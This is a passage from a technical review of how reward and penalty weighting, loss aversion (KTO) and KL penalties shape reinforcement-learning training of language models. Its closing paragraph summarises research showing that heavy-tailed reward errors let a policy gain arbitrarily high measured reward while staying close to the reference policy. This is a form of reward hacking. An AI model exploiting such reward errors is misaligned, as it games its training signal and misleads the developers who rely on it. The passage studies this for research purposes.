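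In GRPO the advantages add up to zero, so $C=0$ and the update does not directly change the logit of an unsampled response. In the worked example with 4 of 16 correct, the rewards total +6.93 and the penalties −6.93. Dividing the rewards by ten gives $C=-6.24$, which raises the logit of an unsampled response with probability 0.01 by 0.062 times the step size. Multiplying the original rewards by ten instead gives $C=+62.4$, which lowers the same logit by 0.62 times the step size.

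The theorem is less informative about real models than this example suggests. The push on an unsampled response is proportional to its probability, so it is practically zero for a specific answer of several hundred tokens. The push also does not depend on whether the response is correct, so an unsampled mistake gains as much as an equally likely solution. In a neural network, all responses share parameters, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training can change an unsampled response's probability if its gradient is aligned with those of the sampled responses. Any benefit from unequal weights must come mainly through these shared parameters.

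Their experiments tested the two tenfold changes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO as the control. Multiplying the rewards by ten made entropy fall fastest and hurt performance on MATH and AIME 2025 when the model had more than 16 attempts. Dividing the rewards by ten raised entropy and improved pass@k over GRPO on all three mathematics tests. At 256 attempts, the model trained this way kept up with the original model, whereas GRPO fell behind it on two of the tests. In a control that matched the entropy by other means, performance got worse and the model repeated itself.

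With rewards weighted at a tenth, however, training could become unstable and collapse in its later stages. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfident incorrect responses had displaced correct ones. Zhu and colleagues also weighted rewards at 0.1 and saw no decline, but they applied the factor at a different stage. Yu and colleagues applied it after GRPO had balanced the total rewards and penalties on each question, so penalties outweighed rewards by ten to one throughout training. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the raw scores, so the ratio of penalties to rewards depended on how often the model succeeded. It was ten to one on a question that the model got right half the time, 3.3 to one at a success rate of 75%, and one to one at 91%. Their mixture therefore became more balanced as the model improved, which may have kept training stable.

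The schemes also differ on questions that the model never gets right. In GRPO, all advantages on these questions are zero, so dividing them by ten has no effect, while raw penalties still update the model. Experiments that put "more weight on penalties" can therefore give the model quite different feedback on the easiest and hardest questions.

### How too much of either can narrow learning

Decugis and colleagues ran longer experiments on larger models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, they taught the smaller model to reason from examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model initially solved about 30% of the training problems, and the larger one solved about half of those left after the researchers removed the easy ones. They tested both models on new programming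 problems and on AIME mathematics problems, which were not used in the reinforcement learning.

AsymGRPO, their method for changing the balance of rewards and penalties, leaves the advantages of correct responses unchanged and divides those of incorrect ones by $\delta$. At $\delta=1$ it is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 doubles the penalties, and a value of 2 halves them. The average update shows that the method also changes the focus on easy or hard questions, although it is intended to change only the balance. With $\delta=0.5$ the weights on correct and incorrect responses add up to $1+p$, so a question with a success rate of 90% counts 1.73 times as much as one with a success rate of 10%.

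For the change in entropy after one step, Decugis and colleagues give this approximation:

$$\Delta H\approx\eta\left[(m_S-m_F)\,H-\operatorname{Cov}(A,\log\pi)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, $m_S$ and $m_F$ are the total weights on successes and failures, and the covariance measures whether high-advantage responses were already likely. If they were, reinforcing them narrows the policy, even when the weights are balanced. The first term adds an effect of unequal weights that grows with the current entropy.

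The formula's first term has the wrong sign. As printed, it implies that giving more weight to successes increases entropy, but the accompanying text describes the opposite. The experiments support the text, since entropy fell faster when successes had more weight and more slowly when failures did. (One figure's caption gives $\delta<1$ for both cases, but favouring successes requires $\delta>1$.) More fundamentally, adding the same amount to every advantage doesn't change the average on-policy update, so an effect that depends only on the imbalance would have to come from the finite sample, the reuse of data or clipping. The measured relation between imbalance and entropy is therefore better evidence than the formula.

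Decugis and colleagues think that favouring successes narrows the policy because the correct programs resemble one another, so reinforcing them concentrates probability on a small set of solutions. The failures are more scattered, but their variety made the changes that penalties produced in the network's weights less varied.

The researchers examined the output layer, which turns the network's summary $h$ of the text so far into logits. Each response changes this layer by an amount that depends on its $h$. Suppose two failures have the summaries (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two successes have (1, 1) and (1, 0.8). If the update weights all four summaries equally for a particular token, the failures add up to (2, 0) and the successes to (2, 1.8). The failures' second numbers cancel because they have opposite signs. Over many failures, only the direction they share remains, and in these runs updating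 in that direction suppressed tokens that don't belong in code.

This pattern appeared in the trained models. The researchers subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from those after it and measured how much of the squared change in the output layer lay along its strongest single direction. The share was about 61–62% for balanced methods at 7 billion parameters and 78–96% for methods that favoured failures. The output layer also accounted for up to 90% of the size of the whole change under methods that favoured failures, compared with less than 10% under balanced training. From about step 600, successive updates in the runs that favoured failures pointed in almost the same direction.

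These runs improved quickly at first in both reward and pass@1. Later, their reward and pass@100 fell, and GRPO caught up. They also did worse on AIME mathematics, which suggests that the model had adapted narrowly to programming problems. Their entropy stayed high throughout, which explains how Decugis and colleagues could find no relation between entropy and pass@100. A policy can spread its probability widely over tokens without solving a wider range of problems.

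### Changing the balance during training

Both teams concluded that a fixed preference for penalties was unsafe over a long training run, and they designed schedules that vary that preference during training. Yu and colleagues' method, A-GRAE, starts with reduced rewards and restores them as the batch's average score rises, while shifting emphasis from easy questions to hard ones. Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, does almost the reverse.

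| Method | Rewards and penalties | Emphasis among questions |
|---|---|---|
| A-GRAE | Penalties outweigh rewards early, then become equal | From easier to harder |
| FADE | Equal early, then penalties may outweigh rewards | From harder to medium |

FADE uses the current entropy and success rate to set two numbers. The first is $\delta=1+H-H^*$, limited to between 0.3 and 1, where $H$ is the current entropy and $H^*$ is a target, normally half the initial entropy. While entropy is above the target, rewards and penalties are equal. If it falls 0.4 below, $\delta$ becomes 0.6 and the penalties grow by two thirds. The second number sets the difficulty at which a question has the most weight. When the success rate is 30%, questions that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts have the most weight, and by 60% the most weight has moved to questions it solves in half of its attempts.

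With this schedule, the smaller model reached its highest pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed method, and the larger one 2,000 steps earlier. Both also had a better combination of accuracy and diversity. Entropy collapsed without the change in penalties, and the models lost diversity without the change in difficulty. The target has to be chosen with care because a higher one brings in the stronger penalties sooner. At a target of 0.5, the strongest direction accounted for 54% of the change in the output layer after 33,000 steps. At a target of 1.3, it accounted for 91% after 30,000 steps, as in the runs that favoured failures throughout.

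A-GRAE also improved on GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised pass@1 on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3% and pass@256 from 95.0% to 96.5%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, a gain of three problems. But A-GRAE had almost no advantage over Zhu and colleagues' fixed weight of 0.1. Across all numbers of attempts, it averaged 90.8% on MATH, against 90.1% for the fixed weight, and 30.9% on AIME 2025, against 31.1%. Almost all the fixed-weight scores are identical to those Zhu and colleagues had published, so they may not come from a new run under the same conditions.

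The opposite schedules may suit models with different starting points. Yu and colleagues found that easy questions helped most at the beginning, they think because the model was learning the answer format and basic reasoning patterns. Decugis and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had learned these from examples beforehand, so it could start on harder questions. A-GRAE uses penalties early to encourage exploration and withdraws them before they destabilise training, while FADE delays them until the policy has narrowed. Neither team tested its schedule against the other's, so it isn't clear which order is better, or whether the order matters as much as avoiding a large, prolonged imbalance.

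### Beyond text and beyond small models

Yu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images. On geometry problems with diagrams, A-GRAE raised accuracy from GRPO's 43.5% to 45.7%. On medical questions, it gained 1.0 point for MRI scans, 1.4 for CT scans and 8.1 for X-rays. So the method can help outside text, but these tests changed both the emphasis on difficulty and the balance of rewards and penalties, and they measured only first-attempt accuracy (pass@1). When Yu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on text, the change in difficulty emphasis mainly improved pass@1 and the change in balance mainly improved pass@k. The gains on images may therefore come more from the change in difficulty emphasis.

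These experiments all use answers that a verifier can mark right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues say it is an open question how one-sided training would behave with graded feedback, such as scores for the quality of an essay or of each step in an argument. With graded scores, a reward-only run would first need a cutoff between good and bad responses, and the results would depend on where the developer put it. The experiments also do not cover agents that act over many turns and receive feedback along the way.

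Across several models, training on rewards alone reduces variety, and penalties need some reward to keep working. Whether penalties alone help at all depends on the starting model and perhaps on how often the developer reuses each batch. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models or models built on them, and the largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters.

These models also had room to improve. On the 2024 AIME, the best method in *Rethinking Sample Polarity* brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 31.5% and the distilled model to 65.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in the first worked example, had reached 77.9% on the same competition, and the strongest systems have since scored well above that. If a model already solves nearly all its training questions, penalty-only training would have few failures to penalize unless the developer found harder questions.

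## Weighting losses more heavily than gains

Zhu and colleagues trained their models by adjusting a policy directly, and when answers were only right or wrong, heavier penalties left the average direction of training unchanged. If an agent instead chooses by comparing estimated values, learning more from bad outcomes than from good ones makes it undervalue uncertain options and turn down gambles that would gain it reward on average.

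### Unequal steps for good and bad surprises

A value-learning agent, such as one trained with Q-learning, moves its estimate $V$ of what an option pays part of the way towards each payoff. The gap between the payoff and the estimate is the surprise. With a single step size, the estimate settles around the average payoff. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002 to use two step sizes, and Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write their rule as

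$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,u\,(x-V),\qquad u=\begin{cases}1-\kappa & \text{if } x\ge V\\ 1+\kappa & \text{if } x<V\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the payoff, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\kappa$, between −1 and 1, sets the attitude to risk. The step size is $a=\alpha(1-\kappa)$ for good surprises and $b=\alpha(1+\kappa)$ for bad ones.

Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal chances. A win raises the estimate by $a(1-V)$ and a loss lowers it by $bV$. The estimate comes to rest where the two balance on average:

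$$\tfrac12\,a(1-V)=\tfrac12\,bV\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Equal step sizes give an estimate of 1/2, the true average. If $b$ is twice $a$, the estimate settles at 1/3, so the agent prefers a certain 0.4 to a gamble that averages 0.5. It would value the gamble at 0.5 only if the chance of winning rose to two thirds.

The rule gives extra weight to payoffs below the agent's current estimate, whether or not those payoffs are negative. An agent that expects −1 and gets −0.5 has had a good surprise. This is why subtracting 1 from both payoffs of the gamble lowers the estimate by exactly 1, to −2/3. A guaranteed payoff stops causing surprises once the agent has learned it, so its estimate is correct whatever the step sizes.

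In a task with several steps, the agent compares its estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so it lowers its estimate to account for risk at every uncertain step. It therefore values the same chance of a reward less when the uncertainty resolves in stages. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 only if two coin flips both succeed. With $b$ twice $a$ and no discount, its estimate is 1/3 after the first success and 1/9 at the start. If a single draw with a probability of 1/4 decided the reward, the estimate would be 1/7.

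In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) treat the two step sizes as a special case of passing each surprise through a curve before learning from it. The agent avoids risk if the curve bends downwards and seeks risk if it bends upwards. A curve that bends downwards in some places and upwards in others can reproduce the human tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. In an investment task, this kind of model fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary value learning.

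Delétang and colleagues replace the two fixed weights with a smooth function of the surprise. For normally distributed payoffs, the estimate settles at the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious. They trained agents to cross a small grid within 25 steps to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. Each step spent in water gave a reward of −1, and half the time a wind pushed the agent in a random direction. The most cautious agent took the longest path away from the water, and the most risk-seeking one walked right beside it. Time in the water rose steadily with $\beta$, but the agent with $\beta=0$ had the highest average return. The most cautious agent sometimes failed to reach the goal.

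Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, object to variance as a measure of risk because it penalizes an uncertain prize as much as an uncertain harm. They prefer measures based only on the worst outcomes, such as the average return over the worst few percent of cases. Their objection applies less to the rule with two step sizes. With $b$ twice $a$, a 1% chance of winning 100 is worth 0.50 to the agent instead of 1, while a 1% chance of losing 100 is worth −1.98 instead of −1. The two gambles have the same variance, but the rule lowers the value of the possible loss by almost twice as much as that of the possible win.

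Psychologists use the same rule to model people. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* describes a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues in which participants chose, for example, between a certain 20 cents and even odds of 0 or 40 cents. According to Mahajan and Seymour, a model with two step sizes fitted the choices best, and participants with a larger step for bad surprises were more averse to risk. But *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites other research in which people and some animals gave more weight to good surprises. A cautious choice also doesn't prove that someone learns with two step sizes, since *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* reproduces a range of attitudes to risk in simulations without them.

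### Separate learners for rewards and punishments

Another way to treat losses differently is to give them a separate learner. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, send positive rewards to one learner and negative rewards to another. The split matters because the learners estimate future rewards using different next actions. In MaxPain, an earlier method of this kind, the reward learner uses the best next action and the punishment learner uses the worst. If both learners evaluated the same policy and the agent added their estimates, the split would change nothing, because the two parts add up to the original reward.

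Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. An ordinary learner assigns no penalty to the square next to a wall, because the agent can always turn away. The punishment learner gives that square a value of −1, the next square out −0.9 and the one after that −0.81. The agent therefore gets a warning before it reaches the wall, but the negative values also reflect crashes that a competent agent would never have.

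MaxPain and its successors train the two learners largely independently and combine them when the agent chooses an action. In Wang and Uchibe's method, klDMP, each learner also affects the other's training, through a penalty on the KL divergence between their policies. The resulting goal-seeking policy is

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left[\eta\,Q^+(s,a)\right]$$

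where $\pi_{\text{avoid}}$ is the policy that avoids punishment, $Q^+$ is the reward learner's estimate and a smaller $\eta$ strengthens the coupling. Suppose the avoiding policy gives a shortcut a probability of 0.1 and a detour 0.9, while the reward learner values them at 1.0 and 0.9. With $\eta=10$, the goal-seeking policy takes the shortcut 23% of the time, but with $\eta=100$ it takes it almost always.

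Early in training, the policies can strongly favor some actions before their estimates are accurate, and each then skews the other's learning. Wang and Uchibe reduce this problem by mixing each policy with a uniform one before it influences the other learner. They also store the two learners' experiences separately. Without separate storage, strongly coupled agents in a three-room grid failed to navigate stably and often reverted to risky shortcuts.

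A later experiment tested klDMP on a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, using three mazes and five runs per method. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. DQN, a standard value-learning method, took the longest routes and collided most. softDMP, the uncoupled predecessor of klDMP, learned quickly and took efficient routes, but its collision rate varied more in the hardest maze. klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first, but later took competitive routes and had a steadier collision rate.

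The coupling may not explain klDMP's better results. Wang and Uchibe tuned klDMP's settings in this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. For klDMP, they chose $\eta=1000$ and a 60% share for the uniform policy. If the robot has four actions, these settings let the avoiding policy change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 3.7. A difference of only 0.0013 in estimated value cancels that effect, whereas the goal is worth 5. A fairer test would tune softDMP as thoroughly as klDMP.

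### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, measures gains and losses from a reference point instead of looking only at final wealth. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the value function that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992:

$$v(d)=\begin{cases}d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain }(d\ge 0)\\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a loss }(d<0)\end{cases}$$

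Here $d$ is the outcome minus the reference point. The median values in the experiments were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. With these values, winning \$100 is worth 57.5 and losing \$100 is worth −129.5, so an even bet on \$100 is unattractive. The prize would have to be about \$251 to make up for a possible loss of \$100. (The full theory also adjusts probabilities, because people overweight rare events. These figures leave that out.)

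The parameter $\lambda$ produces loss aversion by making the curve steeper below the reference point. The exponent flattens the curve away from that point on both sides, which makes people avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses. For example, a certain loss of \$50 is worth −70.4, and an even chance of losing \$100 or nothing is worth −64.7, so even a loss-averse person takes the gamble.

Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate loss aversion with a person who takes a certain \$60 over a gamble that pays \$100 with 80% probability and \$60 otherwise. The gamble's mean is \$92, not the \$80 they give. It also never pays less than \$60, so loss aversion gives no reason to refuse it.

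### From the value function to a training loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted this function to train language models and called the result Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, which are easier to collect than the pairs of responses to the same prompt that DPO needs.

To apply the value function, they first need a quantity that can count as a gain or a loss. They use the log-ratio

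$$r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely response $y$ to prompt $x$ has become relative to the reference policy. If training has doubled its probability, $r$ is 0.69. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of this log-ratio over the responses that the current model would write, which is its KL divergence from the reference policy. It starts at 0 and rises as the model moves away.

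The exponent $\alpha$ makes optimisation numerically unstable, so they replace the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens on both sides. The value of an example is

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_D-v$ over desirable examples and $\lambda_U-v$ over undesirable ones. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ take the place of $\lambda$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. With $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=2$ and both weights at 1, a response with $r=12$ has a value of 0.73 if it is desirable and 0.27 if it is undesirable.

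Differentiating the loss, with $z_0$ held fixed, gives the strength of the push on a response's log-probability:

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,[1-\sigma(u)],\qquad u=\beta(r-z_0)$$

KTO raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The gradient with respect to $r$ is largest at $r=z_0$ and shrinks in both directions. With $\beta=0.1$, it is below 3% of its maximum when $r$ is 50 above or below $z_0$. KTO therefore nearly stops penalising a response once it is far less likely than under the reference policy, which limits the damage that continued penalties can do when training on fixed data. Desirable responses whose probability has fallen that far also have almost no effect on training. This helps if they are mislabelled, but the model may also fail to learn from correct examples that are hard.

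Because sampling new responses to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the moving reference point stops the model from improving its score by crudely raising $r$, because $z_0$ rises too. But training doesn't differentiate $z_0$, so an example whose $r$ has risen exactly as much as $z_0$ still gets the strongest push. The reference point therefore controls when examples lose their influence but doesn't pull the model back.

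### How KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with KTO and with DPO, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Without prior training on good responses, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The four Pythia models showed no significant difference. KTO also beat DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama when the researchers unbalanced the data by discarding 90% of the desirable examples.

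The table gives percentage scores for a model based on Mistral-7B after one pass through a standard preference dataset. GSM8K contains math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that is steeper for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
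| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with $\lambda_U$ twice $\lambda_D$ | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with $\lambda_D$ twice $\lambda_U$ | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A straight line has a constant slope, so the penalties never shrink, however unlikely the response becomes. This probably caused the collapse, and attitudes to risk probably had little to do with it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of the success of DPO and similar methods to human biases, such as loss aversion, in the methods' loss functions. The paper's results give little support for loss aversion as the reason. Standard KTO is not loss-averse, because its logistic curve is symmetric around the reference point and its default weights are equal. Making it loss-averse, either with the steeper curve for losses or by doubling the weight on undesirable examples, lowered both scores. However, doubling the weight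 raised the score on a coding benchmark from 30.9% to 32.2%.

Their advice on weights also favours gains. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, they recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, $\lambda_D$ should be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. They think benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and suggest that the opposite balance may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

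These comparisons date from 2024, and KTO did less consistently well in a later test on reasoning models. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to answer factual questions and compared KTO with imitation of good responses. On open-domain questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored slightly higher with KTO than with imitation (35.5% against 34.4%), but a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored lower (8.5% against 10.9%). The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 29.9% before training and 29.2% after KTO. The study did not include DPO, so it doesn't show whether KTO's earlier lead over DPO would hold for these models.

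### Loss-averse training and loss-averse models

A value learner that updates more strongly after bad surprises underestimates uncertain payoffs, and it becomes risk-averse because it uses those estimates to choose. In KTO, by contrast, doubling $\lambda_U$ has the same average effect as including every undesirable example twice. The model learns more from the responses that people disliked, but the weight does not make it value an uncertain payoff below its average.

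The weights can still make a model cautious in a narrower sense. Suppose a share $q$ of raters approve of a response and the rest disapprove. All the ratings concern the same response, so $r$ and $z_0$ are the same for each, and the combined push is proportional to

$$\lambda_D\,q-\lambda_U\,(1-q)$$

With equal weights, training pushes a response upwards if a majority approves of it. With $\lambda_U$ twice $\lambda_D$, approval has to exceed two thirds, so training discourages responses that divide people. Two thirds is also the chance of winning at which the value learner with $b$ twice $a$ valued the gamble at 0.5. Conversely, the recommended correction for scarce desirable examples can greatly lower the approval needed. With $\lambda_D$ ten times $\lambda_U$, 10% is enough for an upward push. This is reasonable if the data collection missed most of the approvals, but not if most of the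 responses were really bad.

A developer can also build loss aversion into the scores. Suppose a model can accept or decline a bet with a 50% chance of winning, where winning scores +1, losing scores −2.25 and declining scores 0. Accepting averages −0.625, so the best policy is to decline, and a model can learn this by maximising its average score, with no asymmetry in the learning rule. After this training, the model might or might not decline a bet described in words that puts a user's money at stake.

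Whether training makes a language model loss-averse in general is an empirical question. KTO's benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning and the quality of answers, but not choices between gambles. KTO's value function describes how a person might judge the model's output, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

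A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same data with different ratios of $\lambda_U$ to $\lambda_D$, then offer each copy the same gambles. Niv and colleagues' choice between a certain 20 cents and even odds of 0 or 40 cents would measure risk aversion over gains. An even chance of winning 30 cents or losing 20 cents would help to detect loss aversion. The test needs a copy with equal weights as a control, because equal weights do not guarantee a neutral attitude to risk. Delétang and colleagues found that even their agent with symmetric updates was slightly risk-averse when choosing between certain and uncertain payoffs, which they attribute to random exploration during training.

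## Penalties for departing from a reference policy

KTO measures gains and losses from a reference policy, but it does little to keep the model close to that policy. Most methods for training chatbots on human preferences add an explicit penalty for departing from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reference policy already writes fluent, reasonable text, and the reward model's scores are most reliable on such text because it learned from similar text.

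The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a complete response to a given prompt, and $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in Razin and colleagues' version. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats.

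### The best policy under the penalty

To find the policy that maximises $J$, put both terms under one sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

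Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability 0.01, and that response has a reward 5 higher than every other response. With $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the response's odds by $e^5$, or 148, which raises its probability to 0.60. With $\beta=2$, the factor is $e^{2.5}$, or 12, and the probability rises to 0.11.

At the optimum, the penalty exactly cancels the better response's advantage in reward. With $\beta=1$, the better response scores $5-\log(0.60/0.01)=0.91$ after the penalty, and the others score $0-\log(0.40/0.99)=0.91$. Cao and colleagues point out that this equality holds for every response that the reference policy can produce, so the optimal policy gives each of them a nonzero probability. Two responses with equal rewards also keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy.

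The optimum depends only on $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and $\beta$ is 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. On a question that the reference policy gets right once in a million attempts, the best policy would fail only about once in 72,000. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a penalty always keeps the best policy short of full correctness, but the shortfall in this example is so small that the penalty mainly affects the path that training takes.

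### New behaviour and lost behaviour

KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the current policy's probability. A response that the model has learned to give often therefore counts heavily, while one that it has almost stopped giving hardly counts. The table shows the penalty in nats for changing one response's probability while the others keep the same relative probabilities.

| Change from the reference policy | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the usual penalty | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite direction |
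|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 up to 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| From 0.5 down to 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| From 0.5 down to 0 | 0.69 | Infinite |

The usual penalty is larger for new behaviour than for lost behaviour, and the penalty for losing a behaviour has a low ceiling. If a model has two equally common ways to solve a problem and stops using one completely, the penalty is 0.69 nats. With $\beta=0.04$, that lowers the objective by 0.028, while a correct answer adds 1. The best policy would keep both methods, since they receive the same reward, but the penalty does little to bring back a model that has drifted to one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to settle on one outcome, and that a KL penalty only pushes against it, so developers have to tune $\beta$ carefully.

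The opposite direction, which papers call forward KL (the usual one is reverse KL), is expensive when the model drops something the reference policy did often. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives its optimum:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the response with a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward 5 above the rest, the two penalties give these probabilities at the optimum.

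| $\beta$ | Usual direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

When $\beta$ is large, the new response is much less likely under the usual penalty than under the opposite one. When $\beta$ is small, the other responses almost vanish under the usual penalty but keep a tenth of the probability under the opposite one. As $\beta$ falls, their share shrinks exponentially under the usual penalty and roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under the opposite one. The opposite penalty still does not guarantee variety, because its optimum concentrates on one strategy if the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$.

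Experiments have produced conflicting results on which direction trains better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results on mathematics with the usual direction, and suggests that the opposite one kept entropy higher than was useful. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the opposite direction did much better. However, the reference there was a modified copy of the current policy, and the penalty was meant only to stop the model from discarding plausible tokens, not to make it imitate the reference closely.

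### The penalty token by token

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate the penalty from the sampled ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure: run both models over the generated text and subtract the log-probabilities that they give to each token. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

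A token that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy adds 0.69 nats to the estimated KL divergence, and one that is half as likely subtracts 0.69. The penalty on a single token can therefore be negative, which slightly raises the reward, but the average penalty over samples from the current policy can't be negative. Small departures add up in long responses. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty cancels a reward of 1.

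GRPO does not subtract the log-ratio from the reward. It adds a separate term to the loss, $w-1-\log w$ for each token, where $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. This has the same average as the log-ratio and is never negative, which is why many training programs prefer it. Its gradient is another matter. Differentiating the term for a sampled token gives $(1-w)\nabla\log\pi$. Averaged over tokens from the current policy, the 1 contributes nothing, and the rest is

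$$-\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

On the first update after sampling, GRPO estimates the usual KL penalty but follows the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The resulting push against a sampled token to which the reference policy assigned very low probability is at most $\beta$. In *DeepSeek-R1*, where $\beta$ was 0.001, this is negligible beside an advantage of 1.73. Two papers that both report "a KL penalty" may therefore have restrained their models in different ways. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also notes that the direction and the estimator change a method's properties.

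### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how well the KL penalty protects against a faulty reward. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error and considers how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

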